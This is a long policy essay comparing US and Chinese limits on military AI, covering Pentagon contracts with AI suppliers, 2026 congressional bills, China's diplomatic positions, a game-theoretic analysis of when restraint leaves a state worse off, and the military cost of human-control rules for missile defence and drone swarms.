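The contract text that OpenAI published in early 2026 bars the Pentagon from using the company's AI to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The limit therefore depends on the rules it is supposed to supplement. If the Pentagon decided that a class of weapon needs no human control, the clause would no longer cover it. OpenAI has answered that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes do not loosen it. That helps if it holds up, but the 2023 directive calls for human judgment, not human control, so it is hard to name a weapon that the clause prohibits and the directive allows.

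Google's agreement covers classified work and permits "any lawful government purpose", according to press reports summarised by Fudan University. It says that the Pentagon should not use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision and control. Here too, the Pentagon decides what "appropriate" means. Google cannot veto lawful government operations.

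Fudan University points out that by May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to run AI on its classified networks. Officials presented this as a way to avoid depending on one supplier, and it does serve that purpose. But the Pentagon can also easily replace a company that tries to enforce its own policy, so these clauses are more a record of what both sides said they intended than a practical limit.

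### Attempts to legislate in 2026

Members of Congress introduced several bills that would have set limits the Pentagon could not change on its own. The differences between the bills show how hard it is to write such a rule.

The *AI Guardrails Act*, a bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, would prohibit three uses of AI, according to her office's summary: launching or detonating nuclear weapons, domestic mass surveillance, and lethal autonomous weapons "without human involvement". The last two prohibitions closely resemble Anthropic's restrictions. The weapons ban may be milder than it sounds. Slotkin's office says it would ensure that humans set the "left and right parameters" of lethal force, and a commander who gives a weapon a search area and a time limit arguably does that already. In the same summary, her office urges the Pentagon to adopt AI "at speed and at scale",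 so Slotkin evidently saw no contradiction between limits and military strength.

According to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI*, a bill from Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democratic senator from New York, would have the secretary designate some uses as "high consequence", including nuclear missions, lethal targeting, domestic surveillance and cyber operations. Each would need written approval from an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Congress's defence committees would get 15 days' notice or, in certain circumstances, be told within 48 hours afterwards. Suppliers would have three days to report a security breach and seven to report worrying behaviour by a model. The bill covers cyber operations and targeting, which Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Outsiders would learn more under it than under any other proposal, because someone outside the Pentagon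 would hold a record of what the Pentagon had approved.

Small choices of wording could matter as much as these designs. The text of Gillibrand's bill before Congress follows the Pentagon in defining an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets" without further intervention. Another Senate bill that year covers a weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" targets. Because of the "or", the second definition could cover a gunsight that recognises tanks but leaves the firing to a soldier.

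The House bill came from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* reports that it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. Any one of the three is enough, so a weapon that a human only supervises would comply. For the first five years, commanders would also have to confirm AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. Few other proposals deal directly with officers who approve target lists too quickly to check them.

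The House bill also exempts missile defence, which covers Michael's example of the 90-second interceptor. His laser might not need an exemption, because shooting down a drone with no one aboard is hardly an intentionally lethal use. Whether a swarm would need one depends on what it carries and whom it attacks. Three legislators had therefore written a general exception for the sort of case that Michael said exceptions could not handle.

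The proposals that got furthest were in the annual defence authorisation act, which sets military policy. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version with a section on autonomy. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the section drew mostly on a bill by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, with parts of one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, and the Republican majority accepted it into the base text.

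The Senate committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tried to specify what it required. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if it failed. The system would have to record how it selected targets and give operators enough data to monitor it. The committee would also have written the directive's review process into law and set up a database of failures and near misses. It would have prohibited using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it left out Gillibrand's ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

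Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) describes the amendment as a way to override Trump's memorandum and keep people in the kill chain. It would have stopped the Pentagon from abolishing the review on its own. But the committee also told the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons, as the Arms Control Association points out. It assigned the job of checking the weapons' performance to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The academic Zaza Tsotniashvili told Small Wars Journal that such a law might preserve "the appearance of human control" while the substance erodes, which is a fair worry because the rule depends on testers.

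The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive and related policies, and to write its own requirements for approval, testing, human involvement and audit that match the risk. Its rules for weapons were less firm than the Senate's, but its scope was much broader, extending to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* notes that this includes operational planning and the development of targets. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, saw both versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy after a year of quarrels about Iran and the firing of senior officers.

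On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the two bills. The House version is the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Judging by the section headings, its opening titles, on procurement and on research and testing, encourage autonomy more than they restrain it. They provide for standards for networked autonomous defences against small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels, and a plan for formations built around drones. No rule on human judgment appears in those headings.

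The negotiators may still have kept the Senate's limits, because weapons policy can appear in several places in an act of nine divisions. The House committee, for example, put its order to revise the directive much later in its bill, in a title on cyberspace. The opening titles therefore don't show whether the nuclear prohibition and the human-judgment rules survived. None of the text binds the Pentagon until Congress passes it and it becomes law.

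### What China has proposed to others

China has set out its views mainly in papers for international meetings. In its December 2021 position paper on military uses of AI, China asked all countries to act prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage through the technology. It also said that weapon systems should stay under human control, that people should interact with a weapon throughout its life cycle, that operators should be trained, and that humans should bear the final responsibility. This standard is no more precise than the US phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It is also addressed to countries in general, and China did not identify any regulation that applies it to the PLA.

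The papers on autonomous weapons are more specific. In a 2022 working paper, which built on one from 2018, China proposed that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by treaty and described such weapons by five features:

- They are lethal.
- No person intervenes or exercises control during the whole of the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
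- They learn from their surroundings and extend their abilities beyond what people expected.

Most naturally read, China's definition requires a weapon to have all five features, and hardly any real weapon does. The Harpy, which China bought from Israel, is lethal and finds its own target. But it homes in on radar signals, so it does not attack regardless of target, and it does not teach itself new abilities in flight. A new weapon like the Harpy would count as autonomous under the Pentagon's definition and need the senior review, but China's definition would leave it outside the ban. The fourth feature adds little because the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and few commanders would want a weapon with the third and fifth. A treaty on these terms would barely restrict the PLA. China had also signalled in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons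 but not on developing them.

The same working paper has a second category, "acceptable" weapons, which may be highly autonomous but must always remain under human control, comply with the law of war, and allow people to suspend them at any time. Taken literally, these requirements are stricter than Directive 3000.09, which does not require that an operator be able to stop every autonomous weapon. They are quite close to what the Senate committee wanted to put in American law.

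The "unacceptable" and "acceptable" categories leave a gap between them. A drone that nobody can recall but that attacks only radars, for example, fits neither. China has not explained what rule would apply to it, and many of the weapons that armed forces want are likely to fall into the same gap.

China has since repeated this position. In its arms control white paper of November 2025, it again called for a prudent approach to military AI, and in March 2026 its defence ministry insisted that people must lead. This consistency has some value, because a principle is more embarrassing to abandon after a government has repeated it for years. But these are negotiating positions, and a government can propose a rule for everyone that its own army does not yet follow.

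### What PLA writers say, and what the Party needs

Discussion inside the PLA is more varied. In *"AI Weapons" in China's Military Innovation* (2020), the analyst Elsa Kania quoted a 2011 definition from the PLA's dictionary of military terms, which describes an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. The definition gives no role to an operator, but it only describes a type of weapon and doesn't set rules for when anyone may use it.

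Other writers sound more cautious. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology read dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found defence experts who doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough and complained about poor data, sensors and networks. In July 2025 an article in PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, warned that faulty humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately and called for research on the law and ethics of using them. Much of this resembles Dario Amodei's argument about reliability and, like his argument, weakens as the technology improves. Articles by officers also don't have the force of orders.

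The Communist Party has a more durable reason for caution. Its founding rule for the army is that "the Party commands the gun." Political commissars share authority with commanders, and the constitution gives the chairman of the Central Military Commission, currently Xi Jinping, overall responsibility for the commission's work. A system that could escalate without human approval would take power away from the Party's top leaders. This counts against Robert Work's prediction that authoritarian governments will lean toward full automation.

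The Chinese Communist Party's need for central control gives it only some reason to limit autonomous weapons, because central control doesn't require a person near the weapon who can refuse. The PLA's own press has complained for years that some officers cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions. Leaders who believe this might like machines that carry out the centre's plan exactly, with fewer junior officers in between. If the top command ordered an attack and automated everything after the order, the attack would be under central control but would fail most definitions of human control.

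The Party's interest is most compatible with human control in the case of nuclear weapons. Chinese defence white papers describe the nuclear force as under the direct command of the Central Military Commission, and Xi agreed with Joe Biden in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China has not published a domestic rule on how AI may support warning or launch.

### The rules nobody outside can read

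The PLA certainly has binding rules of some kind. China's Legislation Law lets the Central Military Commission issue military regulations, and the commission does not have to publish their full text. The Data Security Law of 2021 leaves the commission to write separate rules for protecting military data. New commission rules on testing military equipment took effect in February 2022, and state media described them in general terms. An AI weapon presumably has to go through this testing before troops receive it.

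China is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and Article 36 requires it to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law. The United States never ratified the protocol and reviews its weapons under its own policy, so China has the firmer legal duty on this point. Neither China nor the Pentagon publishes the results of its reviews.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the PLA has an equivalent of Directive 3000.09, who would approve a new autonomous weapon, or whether a commander who urgently needed one could get a waiver. American intelligence agencies may know more, but officials who say that China has no guardrails have not published evidence. The lack of published rules is, by itself, weak evidence that none exist, because the PLA publishes few of its internal rules on any subject.

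The first premise, as Admiral Paparo worded it, is wrong. China has a treaty duty to review weapons and a testing regime, and its ruling party has strong reasons not to let machines decide when to fight. Jiang Bin's phrase "unrestricted application" is also inaccurate, because the US military needs approval from several senior officials before it builds most autonomous weapons, although those officials can approve almost anything.

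China has no detailed limit on military AI that outsiders can check. For American planners, that may be nearly as worrying as no limit at all, because they have to prepare for what the PLA might do. The situation is also bad for Beijing, because if the PLA does hold back, it accepts whatever disadvantages restraint brings without getting credit for it.

American openness has limits. Researchers at Fudan could write a detailed critique of the Pentagon's rules from hearings, press reports and the directive itself, and nobody in Washington could do the same for the PLA. But the researchers noted that, because the networks are classified, they could not see how the US military words its prompts, whether it adjusts a model's safety filters or how it uses the answers in a mission. Even some members of Congress struggle to get the technical details. The table below compares the two sets of rules.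 Its last column covers what is public about them, not whether either military obeys them.

| Use | American rule | Chinese rule | Who can change it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Senior review for most new types; "appropriate levels of human judgment"; no ban | Calls for human control and a ban on a very narrow class; internal rules unpublished | US: Pentagon leaders, unless Congress legislates. China: Central Military Commission | US: the directive, but not the reviews. China: diplomatic papers |
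| Decision support | General AI principles; no senior review like the one for weapons | General statements that people must lead | US: Pentagon leaders, unless Congress legislates. China: Central Military Commission | US: principles, hearings and some press accounts. China: journal articles |
| Nuclear launch | Statement of policy in law that carrying out a launch decision takes human action | Direct command by the Central Military Commission; Xi's 2024 commitment | US: Congress for the statute, the president for policy. China: the Party leadership | Both: the commitments, but not the command systems |
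| Cyber operations | Outside Directive 3000.09; general law and policy apply | No published rule specific to AI | US: the president and Congress. China: Central Military Commission | Both: very little |
| Commercial models | Lawful-use contracts, some with wording on human control | No published contract terms | US: the Pentagon and the supplier. China: unknown | US: extracts and press reports. China: almost nothing |

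## When does one side's restraint leave it worse off?

Planners in Washington and Beijing must decide what to let their forces do with AI without knowing how much the other side limits its own. People who make the guardrails argument think the safe choice is then to accept no limits. Whether they are right depends on what each side gains and loses under each combination of choices. Scholars of international relations were studying this kind of problem long before AI was used in weapons.

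### Why seeking safety can make both sides less safe

Critics of unlimited military AI are applying the security dilemma, which John Herz described in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz traced it to the lack of a higher authority to protect states from one another. Each state has to provide for its own safety, so a cycle of alarm and response can start even if none wants to conquer anyone.

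In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) argued that a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars, but states can rarely protect themselves without alarming other states. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that could do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memo on whether to build a railway near the Persian–Afghan border. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and he recommended building. He never considered what would happen if neither did, and Jervis says this omission strongly biased the analysis. Officials similarly leave out the case where both countries limit their AI when they ask only what happens if the United States does and China does not.

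### One game with three sets of payoffs

Suppose two sides each choose "limit" or "no limit" for one military use of AI, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows one side's payoff, which covers its security, the cost of its arms and the risk of accidents. The rival's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed. The figures are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

| Version | Both limit | Only the rival limits | Only this side limits | Neither limits |
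|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

In version A, if the rival limits, this side gets 3 by limiting and 4 by not limiting. If the rival does not limit, this side gets 0 by limiting and 1 by not limiting. Not limiting is therefore a point better whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so neither side limits and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. This is called a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI models, includes a version about autonomous weapons. A government does best in that scenario by accelerating while its rival keeps to limits, and worst if it limits itself and the rival's swarms then outmatch its aircraft. *GT-HarmBench* assumes those payoffs, so the scenario is not evidence that real armies face them.

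Version B is the same except that a side that sets no limits while its rival does gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because its advantage is small or because the alarmed rival soon makes up for it in other ways. Limiting is now better if the rival also limits, by 3 to 2, but not limiting is still better if the rival doesn't, by 1 to 0. The best choice therefore depends on the probability *p* that the rival limits. Limiting brings 3*p* on average, and not limiting brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Limiting does at least as well when 3*p* ≥ *p* + 1, or when *p* is at least 50%.

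Version B is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each would rather share the stag than chase a rabbit alone, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will chase one too.

The 50% threshold depends heavily on how much a side could lose by limiting alone. If its payoff is 0.5 instead of 0, limiting is the better choice once the chance that the rival will limit reaches one-third. If its payoff is −3, because it might lose a war, that chance must be at least 80%. Jervis thought that this fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb reasoned this way, because they believed the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. The programme's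 supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

In version C, a side that limits itself alone gets 1.5, because the systems it has tested and supervised fail less often than the ones it would otherwise have rushed into service. A side that limits itself now gets 3 rather than 2 if its rival does the same, and 1.5 rather than 1 if its rival does not. A side that limits itself alone still gets less than its rival, which gets 2, but dropping its own limits would leave it worse off.

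The strong form of the guardrails argument, that a government should accept no limits, assumes that version A holds for every military use. In version A, "no limit" is the best choice whether or not China has guardrails. In version B, the argument works only if the rival is unlikely to limit itself, so it matters what the PLA's unpublished rules require. In version C, the argument fails even if China has no limits. Which version holds is a question of fact, and the answer can differ between missile defence and nuclear launch.

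Version A is also a poor argument against negotiating, because both sides would still rather have 3 than 1. Each would give up its freedom to build if it could be sure the other had too. Checking that is difficult, and if they play the game repeatedly, it matters even more how quickly each side would notice cheating.

Researchers have a similar disagreement about the race to build superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes how some scholars see the race as a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, restraint by both sides is best for each because a race could lead to war or a loss of control. The paper's own model calculates how harmful racing must be before a pause is in a state's self-interest.

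### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Jervis named two variables that make the security dilemma more or less severe. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier for a state to destroy the other side's army and take its land or to defend its own. This affects arms races, because a state that can offset a dollar of its rival's attacking forces with less than a dollar of defences doesn't need to match everything the rival builds. It also affects crises, because leaders are more tempted to strike first if they would lose the war by letting the other side do so.

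The other variable is whether outsiders can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones. If they can, a state can protect itself without threatening anyone, and a state that starts buying weapons for an attack gives its neighbours some warning.

The worst case is when attack has the advantage and states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Even peaceful states must then behave like aggressors. When defence has the advantage but the weapons look alike, which Jervis thought described most of history, peaceful states can usually tolerate one another's arms. If attack has the advantage but the weapons are distinguishable, aggression remains possible, but states can show what they intend. The safest case is when defence has the advantage and the weapons are easy to tell apart.

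Leaders' beliefs about a technology can matter as much as the technology itself. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to the worst case because its leaders expected a quick victory for whoever attacked first. In fact, trenches and machine guns had given defenders an overwhelming advantage. Leaders today might similarly misread AI, since few have seen two well-equipped armies use it against each other at full scale.

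When attack has the advantage, a side can gain more by being the only one without limits and lose more by being the only one with them, so the payoffs become more like version A. An advantage for defence has the opposite effect. If offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones, a government can limit the weapons that threaten its rival and keep the ones that protect its own people. Restraint then reduces its security less and is easier for the rival to see.

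### Missile defence

A rule might require a person to approve each shot by a weapon that protects a US ship from incoming missiles. The rule could get the crew killed, and it would be just as dangerous to them if China adopted it too, because it would restrict China's interceptors and not the missiles fired at the ship. Both sides might prefer that neither had the rule. Game theorists call this a deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used payoffs of this kind for single rounds of a race, giving each player 2 points if both were unsafe and 1 if both were safe. A government in a deadlock has good reason to reject the limit and doesn't need to cite its rival's behaviour to justify doing so.

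Nuclear deterrence reverses the usual meaning of offence and defence when a country tries to defend its whole territory. Jervis explained that two nuclear powers deter each other as long as both can retaliate, so a shield over one side's cities endangers the other. Some arms controllers in the 1970s therefore opposed missile defences for cities but favoured them for missile silos, because defending silos protected the ability to retaliate.

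Emil Michael's planned space-based interceptor could be a case where restraint leaves the United States worse off. If the interceptor can stop hypersonic missiles, Chinese planners may fear that it could also destroy missiles carrying nuclear warheads. Requiring a person to approve each shot would do little to reassure them, because an American president who had decided on war would give the approval. A cap on the number of interceptors might reassure them more. The approval requirement may therefore be the guardrail that hurts the United States most here, even though China cares about it least.

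### Drone swarms

Jervis discussed two rough tests that help to classify a swarm as offensive or defensive. Weapons that cannot reach far into enemy territory are more useful for defence, and weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. Short-range drones that Taiwan kept near its beaches to sink landing craft would look mostly defensive. The same drones would be well suited to starting a war if they were hidden near an enemy's airfields.

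An outside observer could estimate a drone's range from its size and design, but could not see whether its software waits for a person's approval. If the faster of two swarms usually won, each side would have a strong reason to drop that approval and would have to suspect that the other already had. This is close to version A, and of the four uses, swarms probably give the guardrails argument its best case. But that case assumes that an unsupervised swarm mostly hits the right targets. If it often attacked friendly troops or failed under jamming, the side that kept human approval would give up less, and the payoffs would move toward version C.

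### Cyber tools

Offence and defence are hardest to separate in cyber operations, where the same model can serve both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that work on AI defences can also speed up the development of attacks and shift the balance between them in unpredictable ways. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings of this balance, including how much damage an attack does and how difficult it is, and recommends asking how AI changes the balance instead of which side it favours.

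How much a limit weakens the side that adopts it depends on what the limit covers. A ban on the most capable models would also stop the US military from using them to patch its own systems, which is a serious loss if China keeps using such models to find weaknesses. A rule that a person must approve any attack on another country's power grid would still allow that patching. A government that follows this rule may lose the chance to strike quickly, but if it also repairs its own networks, it reduces what a rival without such a rule could gain, which makes its restraint safer.

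### Nuclear launch

Version C is most plausible for a rule that only people may order a nuclear launch. Jervis argued that although no state can defend itself against a large nuclear attack, deterrence works much as if defence had the advantage. A state whose weapons would survive a first strike can retaliate, so it need not fire first. Letting a machine launch a few minutes sooner would benefit that state little and add the risk of acting on a false alarm like the one Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983. Such a state should keep a person in charge even if its rival does not.

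This reasoning is weaker for a government that doubts its weapons would survive. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) discuss fears that advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defences able to stop every missile. They cite James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat these methods, but note that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis. They also suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

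China has far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States, so it has more reason to worry about an American AI system that tracks its launchers. If the system made Chinese leaders doubt that they could retaliate, it would weaken their reasons for keeping a person in charge of launch decisions, even though Washington might see the system as decision support, unrelated to its own rule about launch.

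### Restraint as a signal

A government that limits itself also gives its rival evidence about its intentions. Suppose Chinese leaders don't know whether the American government has version A's payoffs or version B's. If China does not limit itself, either type of American government gets 0 with restraint and 1 without it. If China does limit itself, the version A government gets 3 with restraint and 4 without it, while the version B government gets 3 with restraint and 2 without it. The version B government should therefore be more willing to risk restraint, so Chinese leaders can treat American restraint as a sign that the government does not want to exploit them.

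The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a formal model of this idea. He concluded that two peaceful states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. The step must involve enough sacrifice that a hostile government would not fake it, but not so much risk that a peaceful one would not dare take it.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played in pairs for money. In the second of two rounds, "peaceful" players had the same payoffs as in version B, with each point worth a third of a dollar. "Hostile" players earned most by exploiting a partner who cooperated. Players knew their own type and the odds that their partner was peaceful, and the experimenters varied the stakes of the first round.

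A cooperative first move was better evidence that a player was peaceful when the stakes were higher. Peaceful players made fewer than 60% of these moves at the lowest stakes but nearly 85% at the highest. Pairs of peaceful players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes had been moderate, as Kydd predicted. But when each player had only a one-in-three chance of being peaceful, 60–80% of peaceful pairs failed to cooperate even after moderate stakes. Washington and Beijing probably resemble these distrustful pairs more than the trusting ones, though students playing for a dollar are only roughly comparable to leaders with advisers, spies and years to decide.

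Montgomery (2006) argued in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that a concession large enough to prove peaceful motives often leaves the state making it vulnerable. This problem remains when defence has the advantage, because peaceful and hostile states will then both buy defensive weapons, and only a very large concession will distinguish one from the other. Montgomery concluded that states can safely reveal their motives through their military posture only if offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones and neither attack nor defence has the advantage.

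Military AI is also hard for a rival to observe. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that Washington can learn nothing from rules the PLA keeps secret. Published rules like the Pentagon's directive are better signals, though Chinese officials have to take the Pentagon's word that it follows them.

A state that is ahead has an extra reason to make its restraint visible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage from powerful AI. Its rival may attack first out of fear of how the leading state will use that advantage, so the leading state tries to show that it would not abuse the advantage.

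### Wanting to stay ahead

The game so far assumes that each side cares only about its own payoff, but governments also care about how they compare with their rivals. Suppose a government adds a fixed amount to its payoff for each point by which it leads and subtracts the same amount for each point by which it trails. In version B, an unlimited side facing a limited one gets 2 and leads by two points. If the government values each point of lead at more than half a point of payoff, that outcome is worth more to it than the 3 it would get if both sides limited themselves, and version B becomes a prisoner's dilemma like version A. In version C, the lone limited side trails by only half a point, so limiting remains best until a point of lead is worth a full point of payoff.

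The objection that restraint leaves one side worse off is strongest where a small advantage could decide a war, for example over Taiwan. It is weaker where being ahead brings little benefit, as with a system that can launch nuclear weapons a few minutes faster.

Whether restraint leaves a state worse off also depends on its rival's aims. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Charles Glaser wrote that a state that wants only security may still see value in expanding if it faces a greedy rival, one that wants gains for reasons other than its own safety. Its stag hunt then becomes a prisoner's dilemma. In *Fear Factor* (2024), an essay on how to recognise a security dilemma, he wrote that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but that an insecure state requires more care. An American official who is sure that Beijing is greedy will therefore see version A almost everywhere.

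### Misjudging the game

Such an official could be wrong, and so could one who trusts Beijing. In version B, a government that limits itself because it wrongly expects its rival to do the same gets 0 instead of 1. If two governments with version B's payoffs each wrongly expect the other to exploit their restraint, each gets 1 instead of 3. Misplaced distrust therefore does more harm with these numbers, but misplaced trust would be worse if a government could lose a war by limiting itself.

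Jervis gives historical examples of both mistakes. When the Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear it, and Senator Tom Connally compared it to a law against burglary. Neither man allowed that the Soviet Union might be honestly afraid. In the 1930s British leaders made the opposite mistake, treating Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances.

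In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson list several reasons why such judgments go wrong, including rivals who misrepresent themselves, imperfect intelligence and ambiguous signals. In the guardrails argument, having "no limit" counts as the cautious response to this uncertainty. Glaser rejected that reasoning in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, arguing that states should not assume the worst when they are unsure, because doing so can support overly provocative policies. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, he argued that whether a military build-up is wise depends on whether the state's security environment requires it.

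### Limits worth keeping regardless

A government may also have legal or moral reasons to keep a limit whatever its rival does. The law of war, for example, forbids American forces to attack indiscriminately even if their enemy does. The game could include such reasons by giving a side extra points whenever it limits itself. More than one extra point would make "limit" the best choice even in version A.

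People will disagree about how many points to add, and soldiers whom a limit would put in greater danger may value it less than officials far from the fighting do. Others would refuse to put a number on it because they believe a machine must never decide to kill a person, and they would still believe that even if the PLA built one that does.

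## How much military advantage do limits give up?

How much a government loses if it alone adopts limits depends on the weapon and the rule. One can test whether limits reduce military capability, and whether the loss matters in war, by asking what a rule forbids and how many seconds, shots or targets a military loses by following it. Emil Michael's scenarios are a good place to start because he chose them as cases where waiting for a person could be fatal.

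### Missiles and drones attacking a base

Since 1980, US Navy warships have carried the Phalanx, a gun that can fire by itself. The crew switches it to automatic when it judges that the ship is in danger. The gun then finds incoming missiles by radar, tracks them and shoots without a further order.

A missile flying at twice the speed of sound, about 680 metres a second, would reach a ship 37 seconds after appearing over the horizon 25 kilometres away. An officer who takes ten seconds to approve each shot uses up more than a quarter of that time, and could not approve shots at four such missiles in time if they appeared together. A rule that only requires an officer to switch the system on, watch it and be able to stop it adds almost no delay.

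The same applies to Michael's 90 seconds. According to SecurityWeek, he was talking about Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence with weapons in space, and he said the Pentagon was working out different levels of autonomy for different levels of risk. Requiring human approval of every shot could ruin such a system, so the second premise is true of that rule, but hardly anyone proposes it. Directive 3000.09 doesn't demand it, and the House bill exempts missile defence.

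A person with only seconds to decide is also a poor safeguard. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

Drones attacking a base usually leave defenders more time. Ukraine faces daily waves of Russian Shaheds, which are in effect flying bombs, and now sends small interceptor drones against them. *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Varenikova, 2026) gives a first-hand account of a test of an interceptor made by SkyFall. The AI spotted the decoy long before the pilot could have. The pilot flew the interceptor closer, told the system to follow the target and let go of the controls, then pressed a button to order the final attack. Another Ukrainian company has automated 95% of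 an interception, according to the defence minister, but an operator still selects the target and authorises the attack.

In this case, the need for pilots is a bigger drawback of human control than the delay. SkyFall can make 50,000 interceptors a month, but training enough skilled pilots is harder, and each can fly only one mission at a time. More automation may eventually let one pilot oversee several. A rule that required a pilot for every interceptor would prevent that gain, while a rule that let one person authorise several would keep most of it. Between November and June, SkyFall's AI assisted in dozens of strikes on Shaheds, out of thousands of interceptions, so human pilots were still making most interceptions without its help.

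### Swarms under jamming

The best argument for autonomy is that it helps drones hit targets despite radio jamming. A pilot steers an ordinary attack drone by watching video from its camera, and both armies in Ukraine broadcast radio noise along the front that cuts the link. With terminal guidance software, the pilot picks a target on the screen and the drone locks onto its image, then steers itself for the last stretch even if the signal drops. One pilot said of a strike 20 kilometres away on what looked like a Russian tank, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it" (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*).

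The think tank CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers in 2025. According to its report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs an average of 1.3 drones for each success instead of almost seven. Manufacturers have a motive to give flattering figures, and some strikes counted as successes landed within a "reasonable radius" of the target instead of on it, but even half the improvement would be large.

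A rule that a person must choose the target gives up none of this gain, because the pilot chooses the target before the software takes over. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, cited a three- to fourfold improvement in Ukraine to support the Pentagon's wish for flexibility, and attributed it to systems that detect and strike autonomously. But CSIS reports the same improvement from autonomous navigation, and found that people still decided whether to engage.

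Requiring a human to select each target becomes a serious disadvantage when a drone loses contact before anyone has seen a target. This is more likely with the longer-range drones that hunt Russian supply trucks. The American-made Hornet flies more than 200 kilometres and can detect, track and engage targets by itself. A defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 in three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting, but did not say how often the software chose the target. If, hypothetically, 30 of every 100 such drones lost contact before anyone saw a target, the rule could waste up to 30 of them. It would waste fewer if each carried a backup target that someone had approved before launch.

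Those drones have mattered in the war. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, describes relentless strikes on Russian convoys since the spring and thinks they may prove decisive. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, noted that moving depots back from the front may not protect an army's supplies, because the drones can wait over long, lightly guarded roads. But a Ukrainian operator told the magazine NV that the Hornet was only part of the reason for the improvement, along with better tactics, experienced crews and closer work with intelligence units.

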